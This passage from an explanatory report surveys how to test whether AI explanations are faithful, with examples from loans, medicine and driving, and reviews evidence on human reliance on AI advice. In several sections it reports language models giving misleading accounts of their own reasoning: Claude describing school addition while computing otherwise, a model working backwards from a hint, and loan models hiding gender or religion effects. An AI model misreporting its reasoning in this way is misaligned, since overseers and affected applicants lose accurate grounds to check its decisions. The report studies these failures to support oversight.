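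The other reasons may also have influenced the answer. If two symptoms each point clearly to the same diagnosis, removing either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, even if both contributed to it. Similarly, repairing one of the car's faults didn't prevent the collision, because either fault was enough to cause it.

Bolla and colleagues found that 21.2 per cent of the cited concepts mattered when the answer was correct, compared with 39.8 per cent when it was wrong. They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Redundant evidence could also explain the difference. An easy case usually contains several clues to the right answer, so losing one is unlikely to change the answer. In a hard case, the model may score two answers almost equally, so almost any change could switch its answer.

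The test also needs a control. Bolla and colleagues separately had each question reworded in ways meant to keep its meaning. By their figures, this changed the answer about 22 per cent of the time on average, nearly as often as removing a cited concept did. For OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, rewording changed 51 per cent of answers and removing a concept only 28 per cent. Some of the changes they counted as evidence of a cause were therefore probably noise.

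*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests justifications that models give after choosing. Small open models chose among quiz options with short profiles, then named an option they had ruled out and the fact its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that kind of fact and asked again. As a control, a separate run used an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

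With three models and four options, a model was more likely to switch to the option it had rejected when given the fact it had called missing than when given a comparison sentence. Among the cases where only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the other sentence, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.5 to 8.3. Neither a second set of models nor a version with six options produced a clear difference. In about 32 per cent of specific complaints, the fact that the model called missing was already in the profile.

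A bank could use the same test. If its model rejects a loan application and cites missing proof of employment, a loan officer can add the proof and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application but now cites the applicant's savings, the first reason was at best incomplete.

### Hiring and lending

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that covers both causes that an explanation omits and stated reasons that did not affect the decision. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified as a nurse. It preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the candidate now described as a woman 70 per cent of the time. The explanations mentioned skills and traits in most runs, and age in more than half, but never gender.

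To compute the measure, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as age and gender, and rewrite the question with one of them changed. They calculate how much each change shifts the distribution of answers (the concept's causal effect) and how often the explanations present that concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across concepts.

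Suppose the bank's language model produced these results, with the causal effect measured as the change in the probability of approval:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.6 | 90% |
| Income | 0.2 | 70% |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0% |

The correlation is 0.47, but it would be 0.88 if gender had no effect and the other figures stayed the same. The correlation alone doesn't show which concept is responsible, so Matton and colleagues also report the pattern behind it. In tests on medical questions, they found that models made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

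This method checks the concepts that appear in each question, but somebody still has to choose which patterns across thousands of decisions to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step for hiring, university admissions and lending. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. The system then creates two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor as hidden if the difference is statistically significant and the explanations cite the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the two decisions differ.

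The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five approved women more often than men with the same finances, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two models favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications, a model described the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem. When the researchers changed a sentence about religion, the model wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

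These average effects are small, and their direction may partly reflect how the researchers edited the applications. The method seems fairly reliable. When the researchers planted biases in a model and told it to keep them out of its reasoning, the method detected 85 per cent of them. However, it can only detect factors that a person or a model has suggested.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the decision to fit the explanation. The method prompts a model for a decision with reasons, deletes everything the reasons don't mention from the input, and prompts the model again. If the explanation for a hiring decision leaves out gender, the second decision can't depend on gender. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, this raised Matton and colleagues' measure of faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.87 for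 one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. Telling the models to ignore other people's opinions helped less.

Deleting the facts a model leaves out of its explanation is attractive when those facts should have been irrelevant. But if a bank's model mentioned only savings, the method would delete the applicant's income and decide the loan without it. The method also depends on a second model to identify and remove the right facts, and the extra calls make it too slow for checking card payments.

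### Tracing causes inside the network

All these tests treat the model as a black box. Researchers with access to its internals can instead intervene on the computation by replacing an internal value and observing the output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field, known as mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a network scores loan applications, and researchers believe that one of its internal values represents twice the applicant's savings. That value is 2 for our applicant and 6 for someone with savings of 3. If the researchers replace 2 with 6 and leave everything else alone, the score should rise from 6 to 10. If it stays at 6, their account of the network is wrong. An account that correctly predicts the results of many such replacements is a causal abstraction, a simplified model with the same causal structure as the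 network. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation in these terms, so it may leave out detail but not important causes.

Large networks have too many internal values to check by hand. The method in *Circuit Tracing* therefore builds a replacement model, in which more readable components imitate parts of the original. From this, researchers compute a graph of influences for one prompt. Each node is a piece of the input, an active internal feature or a possible output. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the influence of one node on another is

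activity of the source × weight of the connection.

The researchers then delete the weakest connections so that people can read the graph.

Such graphs can show that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is false. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When it was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The written steps appeared to lead to 4, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint.

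A refused applicant could do little with such a graph. It covers a single prompt and describes a replacement model that only approximates the original. The calculation also holds the network's attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the network drew on some words rather than others. The method's developers got satisfying insight from it for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Circuit tracing is also slow compared with the decisions it would explain. A computer can calculate the graph, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* human experts then had to work out the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping related features automatically, which reduces the work of labelling them. This research has hardly begun in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026)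 found no clinical study that tested causes among a model's internal values.

### Cars that give reasons as they drive

Some experimental driving systems produce an action and a written reason together. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) describes one, XYZ-Drive, which takes a camera image, a map of the surrounding 25 metres and the next point on the route. One part of its output sets the steering and speed, and another starts a short text giving reasons. XYZ-Drive completed 95 per cent of the test drives, compared with 80 per cent for the previous best system.

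A network that produces a steering decision and a written reason in the same pass can still produce a reason that doesn't match the decision, although Patapati and colleagues argue that using a single pass eliminates such mismatches. The two outputs share most of the computation, but each can use different parts of it. For example, the steering might respond to a shadow on the road while the text mentions a pedestrian who is also in the picture. Rountree and colleagues' comparison networks had the same problem, since they correctly recognised concepts that had little effect on their output.

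Training gives no reason to expect a match either. It penalises errors in steering and speed, jerky driving and predicted collisions, but has no term for the written reasons, and the paper doesn't test them. XYZ-Drive also has a separate collision monitor that can override the network. When it does, the text gives reasons for an action that the car didn't take.

A direct test would be to remove the pedestrian from the scene and check whether the braking and the explanation both change. The simulators described in the previous section could run this test thousands of times. Until someone runs it, an investigator should treat the car's explanation of a crash as a lead to check against the sensor data.

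### What imperfect reasons are good for

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that most of these tests look for failures and ignore how much an explanation tells people. They ask whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer, another language model, sees a model's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

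(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of error that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health and business, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its workings that an outsider lacks.

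This is good evidence that written reasons are informative about how the model decides, and it matters to applicants, who want to know what the model would decide if their savings were higher. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues used the same score on questions where a hint had changed the answer, and found that one model's explanations made predictions clearly worse. Explanations therefore seem to help in ordinary cases but mislead when something improper has influenced the decision, which is when applicants most need them.

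An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch errors. If it lists savings of €1,000 and the file shows €10,000, the loan officer has a reason to stop, whether or not the misreading caused the refusal. Finding no error is much weaker evidence that the decision was sound, because the explanations that hid the influence of religion or gender also looked reasonable. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but test its faithfulness before relying on it as an explanation.

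Many researchers skip that test. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7 per cent made claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. Developers have sometimes been more cautious. In 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

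As of late 2026, a bank therefore can't rely on a language model's own account to explain a loan refusal, and the Dutch regulator also rejects such accounts in its draft. It is safer to have the formula make the decision and use the language model only to put the result into words. The bank can then check the letter against the contributions of −1 and −3 before sending it.

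## Testing whether an explanation is correct

A reader can check the fictional bank's explanation by hand because the formula is known. With a black box, there is usually no known correct explanation to check against, because developers who could look up how it reached its output wouldn't need a post-hoc explanation.

Even with a known formula, a decision can have more than one correct explanation. The three versions of the Shapley value gave different contributions for the same refusal, and each was correct for its own question. Asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible doesn't help much either, because if a model refuses people for a bad reason, such as their race, a correct explanation should look wrong.

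Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. Each of their tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

### Removing the features an explanation names

If low savings are the main reason for a low score, changing the savings should change the score a lot. When the bank replaces our applicant's savings with the average of 2.5, the score rises from 6 to 9. Replacing income with the average raises the score only to 7. Both results fit the contributions of −3 for savings and −1 for income.

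However, the result depends on the value that replaces each removed input. Using zero makes income look more important, as did the earlier comparison with someone who has no income or savings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects how explanation methods rank in removal tests.

Like marginal Shapley values, removal tests can rely on inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle. The output may then change only because the picture is unusual. Passing the test shows only that the output responds to the named features when they are replaced in that particular way.

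Researchers also measure the response in different ways. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output changes when they remove the named features. *Sufficiency* is how closely the output matches the original when they keep only those features. Suppose a lender deducts 4 points if an applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and 3 points for low savings. An applicant with all three problems loses 7 points.

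Removing the missed payments changes nothing, because the high debt triggers the same deduction, while removing the low savings gives back 3 points. An explanation that cites low savings therefore scores better on comprehensiveness. But missed payments alone would lose the applicant 4 of the 7 points and low savings alone only 3, so an explanation that cites missed payments scores better on sufficiency.

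In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, measures how badly the contributions predict the changes in score when someone alters the inputs. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, so a lender has to decide what it is claiming in its explanation before it can choose a test.

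Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. It picks the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

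Yet correcting either of the factors the letter omits would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of those it names. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. The letter is a poor guide even though the Shapley values are exact. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution, because it assigns no effect to either of two problems that each trigger the same penalty.

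A simpler check is whether the contributions add up to the total difference in score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to make them add up pass this check automatically. For our applicant, contributions of −2 and −2 would pass, as would −1 and −3.

### Retraining without those features

A test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", avoids the problem of strange inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed removing from every case the features that an explanation method ranks highest, training a new model on what remains, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new model learns from the altered cases, their strangeness can't explain a fall. But if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, a bank that recorded savings in both euros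 and cents could delete either column without reducing accuracy.

A fall in accuracy shows that the removed features carried information that the others couldn't replace. It is weaker evidence about the original model, and *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR mostly indicates which features matter in the dataset. If our bank removed savings from the data, a new model could partly infer them from income, even if the original model hadn't done so.

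*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs. With the rankings from integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. GradCAM's rankings did much better, but GradCAM also produces smooth maps. Blurring the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the test persistently favours blurry explanations, so some of GradCAM's advantage may come from this bias.

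ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination. Because this took 120 runs, the researchers used a set of small images instead of a large collection.

### Randomising the model's weights

If someone replaces a model's weights with random numbers, a correct explanation should change. If the bank's weights of 1 and 2 became 0.3 and −1.7, the contributions would change from −1 to −0.3 for income and from −3 to +2.55 for savings. A method that still gave −1 and −3 couldn't be describing the formula.

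In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, the heat maps that highlight influential pixels. They randomised the weights of trained image networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. The maps from two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

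In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

The failing methods produced maps very similar to those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A map that outlines a bird can therefore look convincing even if it contains no information about why the network recognised the bird. The maps from integrated gradients also looked much the same after randomisation, but the signs of the contributions no longer matched the original ones, which someone looking only at the picture would have missed.

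Passing the test shows that the explanation depends on the model in some way, but a method that computed meaningless output from the weights would also pass. Failing isn't always conclusive either, because the result can depend on the images used. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), critics modified the test to use images with several objects or parts of objects, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

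### Changing the input slightly

Another test is to change the input very slightly and check that the explanation changes little. An explanation that passes isn't erratic, but it may still be wrong. A method that gave "savings" as the reason for every refusal would pass because its explanation would never change.

A correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between two nearly identical applicants. Suppose, as before, that the bank deducts an extra point from anyone who is below average on both inputs. If two applicants have the same below-average savings and incomes of 4.99 and 5.01, only the first loses that point, so their explanations should differ.

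Advice about what to change has the same problem near a decision boundary, where the best change may switch from one feature to another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose output varies smoothly can fail near the boundary. A bank that chose its method purely for stability might therefore give bad advice to people who narrowly missed getting a loan.

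### Planting a known rule

Researchers can know the right explanation in advance if they create the data themselves. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains a shape from the game Tetris against background noise. The shape determines the right label, so its pixels are the right explanation.

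*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that current methods don't highlight these shapes consistently and sometimes do worse than edge detectors. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) planted simple logical rules in tabular data and found that no method matched the true importances on average across its datasets.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tested LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of a case. LIME ranked the features almost perfectly on one artificial task, but its ranking on another had no correlation with the correct one. A good score on a task built around one known rule is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method will be correct for a model that has learned a different rule.

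A trained model may also fail to learn the planted rule, in which case a correct explanation would score poorly. *VARSHAP* (2025) avoids this problem by programming the rule directly as the model. The fictional bank's formula is also a known rule of this kind, against which explanations can be checked.

Some benchmarks also grade an explanation by whether the features it cites are related to the outcome, when they should check whether the model uses those features. Suppose the bank records savings in December, just after some applicants have received a bonus. The bonus is unrelated to repayment, but subtracting it gives a better estimate of someone's usual savings, so a good model would use it. These benchmarks would wrongly penalize an explanation that cites the bonus, which statisticians call a *suppressor variable*.

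XAI-TRIS creates suppressors by smoothing the noise, so that background pixels help a network correct for noise on the shape. It then counts any importance given to those pixels as an error, although the network may use them. An applicant who asks how the score came about should be told about the bonus, but somebody who wants to know which applicants tend to default should not.

### When methods disagree

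When there is no known correct explanation to check against, many developers run several explanation methods and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed.

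The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. With news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same position. With photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

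Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For our applicant, the gradient is 1 for income and 2 for savings, so savings rank first. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 4 for income and 2 for savings, so income ranks first. Both describe the formula correctly. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients times inputs agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. This is roughly what we would expect if each group measured something different.

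In an online study of how users resolve disagreements between explanation methods, 86 per cent of responses gave either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way to decide.

Later research found that one method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same prediction by the same model five times, each time using a new random sample of 100 people for comparison. On one large credit dataset with one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0 per cent.

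The dataset had only ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 sets of features. The disagreement therefore presumably came from the choice of people used for comparison. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Even the unstable explanations seemed similar when compared by the size of the contributions, probably because the features that switched ranks mattered about equally.

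### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of the most popular methods can't be relied on to do this better than guessing. More computation can reduce random error, but it won't remove this limit.

It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison group. A method is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Shapley values, as SHAP computes them, and integrated gradients have both properties.

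For example, suppose the bank uses one of three rules, each of which adds points for savings to income. The table shows the total score under each rule for someone with an income of 4. The score changes in a straight line between the savings values shown, and the line just above 1 continues below 1.

| Rule | Score with savings of 1 | Score with savings of 1.5 | Score with savings of 2.5 | Contribution of savings |
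|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 9 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 9 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

Saving another €5,000 would raise our applicant's score under rule A, lower it under rule B and leave it unchanged under rule C. But under all three rules, savings contribute 6 − 9 = −3 compared with the average applicant, and income contributes −1, so someone who sees only the contributions can't tell which rule the bank uses.

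The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust the function further from the applicant until it produces the chosen contribution. This requires a type of model flexible enough to allow the adjustment, such as a neural network, and a comparison group that includes people outside the small range around the applicant.

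Suppose a user tries to tell from the contributions whether the bank's rule behaves like A or like B near the applicant. Let specificity be the chance of recognising A-like behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising B-like behaviour, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the contributions can guarantee a better combination.

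Real networks might be easier to explain than the hardest cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets. They used each method's feature contributions to predict whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

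The −3 is still correct despite the theorem, because our applicant did lose 3 points for savings compared with the average applicant. But the bank can't conclude from the −3 alone that saving a little more would help. It can conclude this from its actual formula, which adds 2 points for each extra €10,000 in savings.

### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to ask only about very small changes, for which the gradient gives the right answer. Under rule B the gradient is −2 for our applicant, so saving slightly more would lower the score. The gradient doesn't show that the score rises again after 1.5.

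The bank can also query the model directly by entering savings of 1.1, 1.5 and 3 and reading off the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries it takes to discover that a model responds to a feature. With n queries, the chance of success is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the largest change tested, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a chance of about 92 per cent.

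The number of queries grows exponentially if the features have to change together. For ten features, it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent, or two seconds at 0.1 milliseconds per query. That would be slow for a card payment but fast enough for a letter. The calculation also requires a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, since otherwise it could change sharply between the tested values.

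A third solution is to restrict the model. If the bank only allows models whose score never falls when savings rise, it rules out B, though not C. With an additive model such as the explainable boosting machine, the bank can see what savings contribute to the score at every level. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, so it builds networks that attribute their output to groups of features.

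Constraints on training can also make the removal tests fairer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that also occurred in the model's training. For example, if the test hides words, the model must have been trained on texts with hidden words.

### What a live system can check

A bank can't retrain its model or randomise the weights for every decision, but it can run the explanation method more than once. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary instead of presenting one run as the explanation. In their largest test, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 9.6 seconds each. Five runs per case would take about 48 seconds, which is acceptable for a refusal letter but too slow for an instant payment.

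The model's confidence in its prediction isn't a good substitute. On the large credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Choosing a more stable method may not help either. Replacing the random comparison sample with a fixed summary of typical cases made the runs agree much more closely, but for 78 to 90 per cent of the explanations, the top three features differed markedly from those based on the full data.

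With several runs, the bank can put error bars on each contribution, but it should then compare the contributions within each run. Suppose the contribution of savings ranges from −2.6 to −3.4 and that of income from −2.4 to −3.2. The ranges overlap, but if savings is exactly 0.2 lower than income in every run, their order is certain. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes this point about a related kind of uncertainty. It also suggests that when the order of some features is unclear, the system can still rank groups of features.

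Error bars don't show whether the explanation answers the right question. The contribution of −3 would have no random error under rules A, B and C. Agreement between methods has the same weakness, because Shapley values and integrated gradients would both give −3. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. Comparing methods is useful for finding mistakes in the code, but agreement between them is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

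Before launching a model, the bank can check whether retraining would change the reasons it gives. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable feature rankings on 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. It also proves that if equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no complete ranking can both match every model and stay the same after retraining. The paper misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so its broader claims need checking, but this proof is short and sound.

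Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the contributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The average is useful for learning which features predict repayment, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the refusal came from one particular model that the average may not describe.

If more model calls don't settle which of two reasons comes first, the system can report them as tied. Some explanations may be too unstable even for that, and *RoSHAP* (2026) cites evidence that explanations are especially unstable for inputs unlike the training data. When an explanation is too unstable to report, the system should decline to give one. The lender still owes the applicant reasons, so it should pass the application to a loan officer who can decide on grounds they can state.

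### What a causal claim needs

These tests examine how a model's output depends on its inputs, so passing them can support only claims about the model. Even for those claims, an attribution is a prediction that still needs to be tested by experiment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' Shapley values. For a simple linear readout of those features, the values weakly predicted the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.26) but not whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

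The bank would still need an experiment on borrowers or a defensible causal graph to claim that low savings make people default. Karimi regards the true causal model as the missing standard for checking explanations, but the bank doesn't have that model either.

Defending a graph means giving a reason for each arrow and each omitted arrow. The bank would have to explain, for example, why it believes job security doesn't affect both savings and repayment. It should also say which patterns in the data would count against the graph, and whether its conclusion holds under other plausible graphs.

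## What explanations do to decisions, reliance and trust

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still make decisions worse, because it affects a decision only through the person who reads it. Suppose the fictional bank shows its loan officer "income −1, savings −3" next to the applicant's score of 6. The officer may trust the system more, judge better when to follow it, or make better decisions. Improvement in one of these is weak evidence of improvement in the others.

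### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate a system on a scale. Reliance is behaviour, measured as how often people take the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these outcomes, cites work that separates trust from reliance. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

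Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications, and the system's advice is right for 70 and wrong for 30. These invented figures show how trust could rise while accuracy falls:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Right advice followed, out of 70 | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 30 | 18 | 9 |
| All advice followed, out of 100 | 68 | 81 |
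| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 69 |

With explanations, the officer follows the system more often and makes five more mistakes. The system alone would get 70 decisions right. The officer gets more than that right without explanations, but slightly fewer with them.

The change in accuracy is

p × a − (1 − p) × b,

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the rise in the acceptance rate for right advice, and b is the rise for wrong advice. In the table, this is 0.7 × 4/70 − 0.3 × 9/30 = −0.05.

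If explanations raise the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points, accuracy improves whenever the advice is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore improve decisions a little without helping anyone recognise wrong advice. A bank could get the same improvement by telling its loan officers to follow the system more often.

For a yes-or-no decision, appropriate reliance and accuracy give the same count, because an officer who rejects wrong advice is left with the right answer. They differ when there are more options. A doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis of pneumonia may still choose another wrong one.

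### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

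Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows how much accuracy changed from that level, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, which give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
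| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial doesn't rule out some benefit, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

The heat maps did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one map that highlighted a patient's bones, whose density is related to age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed that patient with pneumonia.

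Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Here they had to notice the bright bones, infer that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. A plain warning such as "this model gives high pneumonia scores to everyone over 80" might have worked better, but the trial didn't test one. The trial also gave clinicians written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

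### What earlier experiments found on average

The trial's result is consistent with an older study of people without medical training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and Zhou (2021) tested participants on three datasets with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

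Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much results typically vary). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

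When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One team's experiments illustrate this pattern with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
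| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, it is hard for explanations to help people judge advice about fake reviews, which people detect barely better than chance. The result is also discouraging for human oversight, because as AI systems improve, more of them will outperform the people who check their work.

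A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people and AI did together between experiments with explanations and those without. The two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI, which weakens the evidence. Results varied far more than chance would produce, so explanations may have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, even if their average effect was near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless concluded that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and study how to divide the work between people and AI.

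### More persuasion, little more discernment

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw reasons written by a language model, including a deliberately extreme attempt to persuade them.

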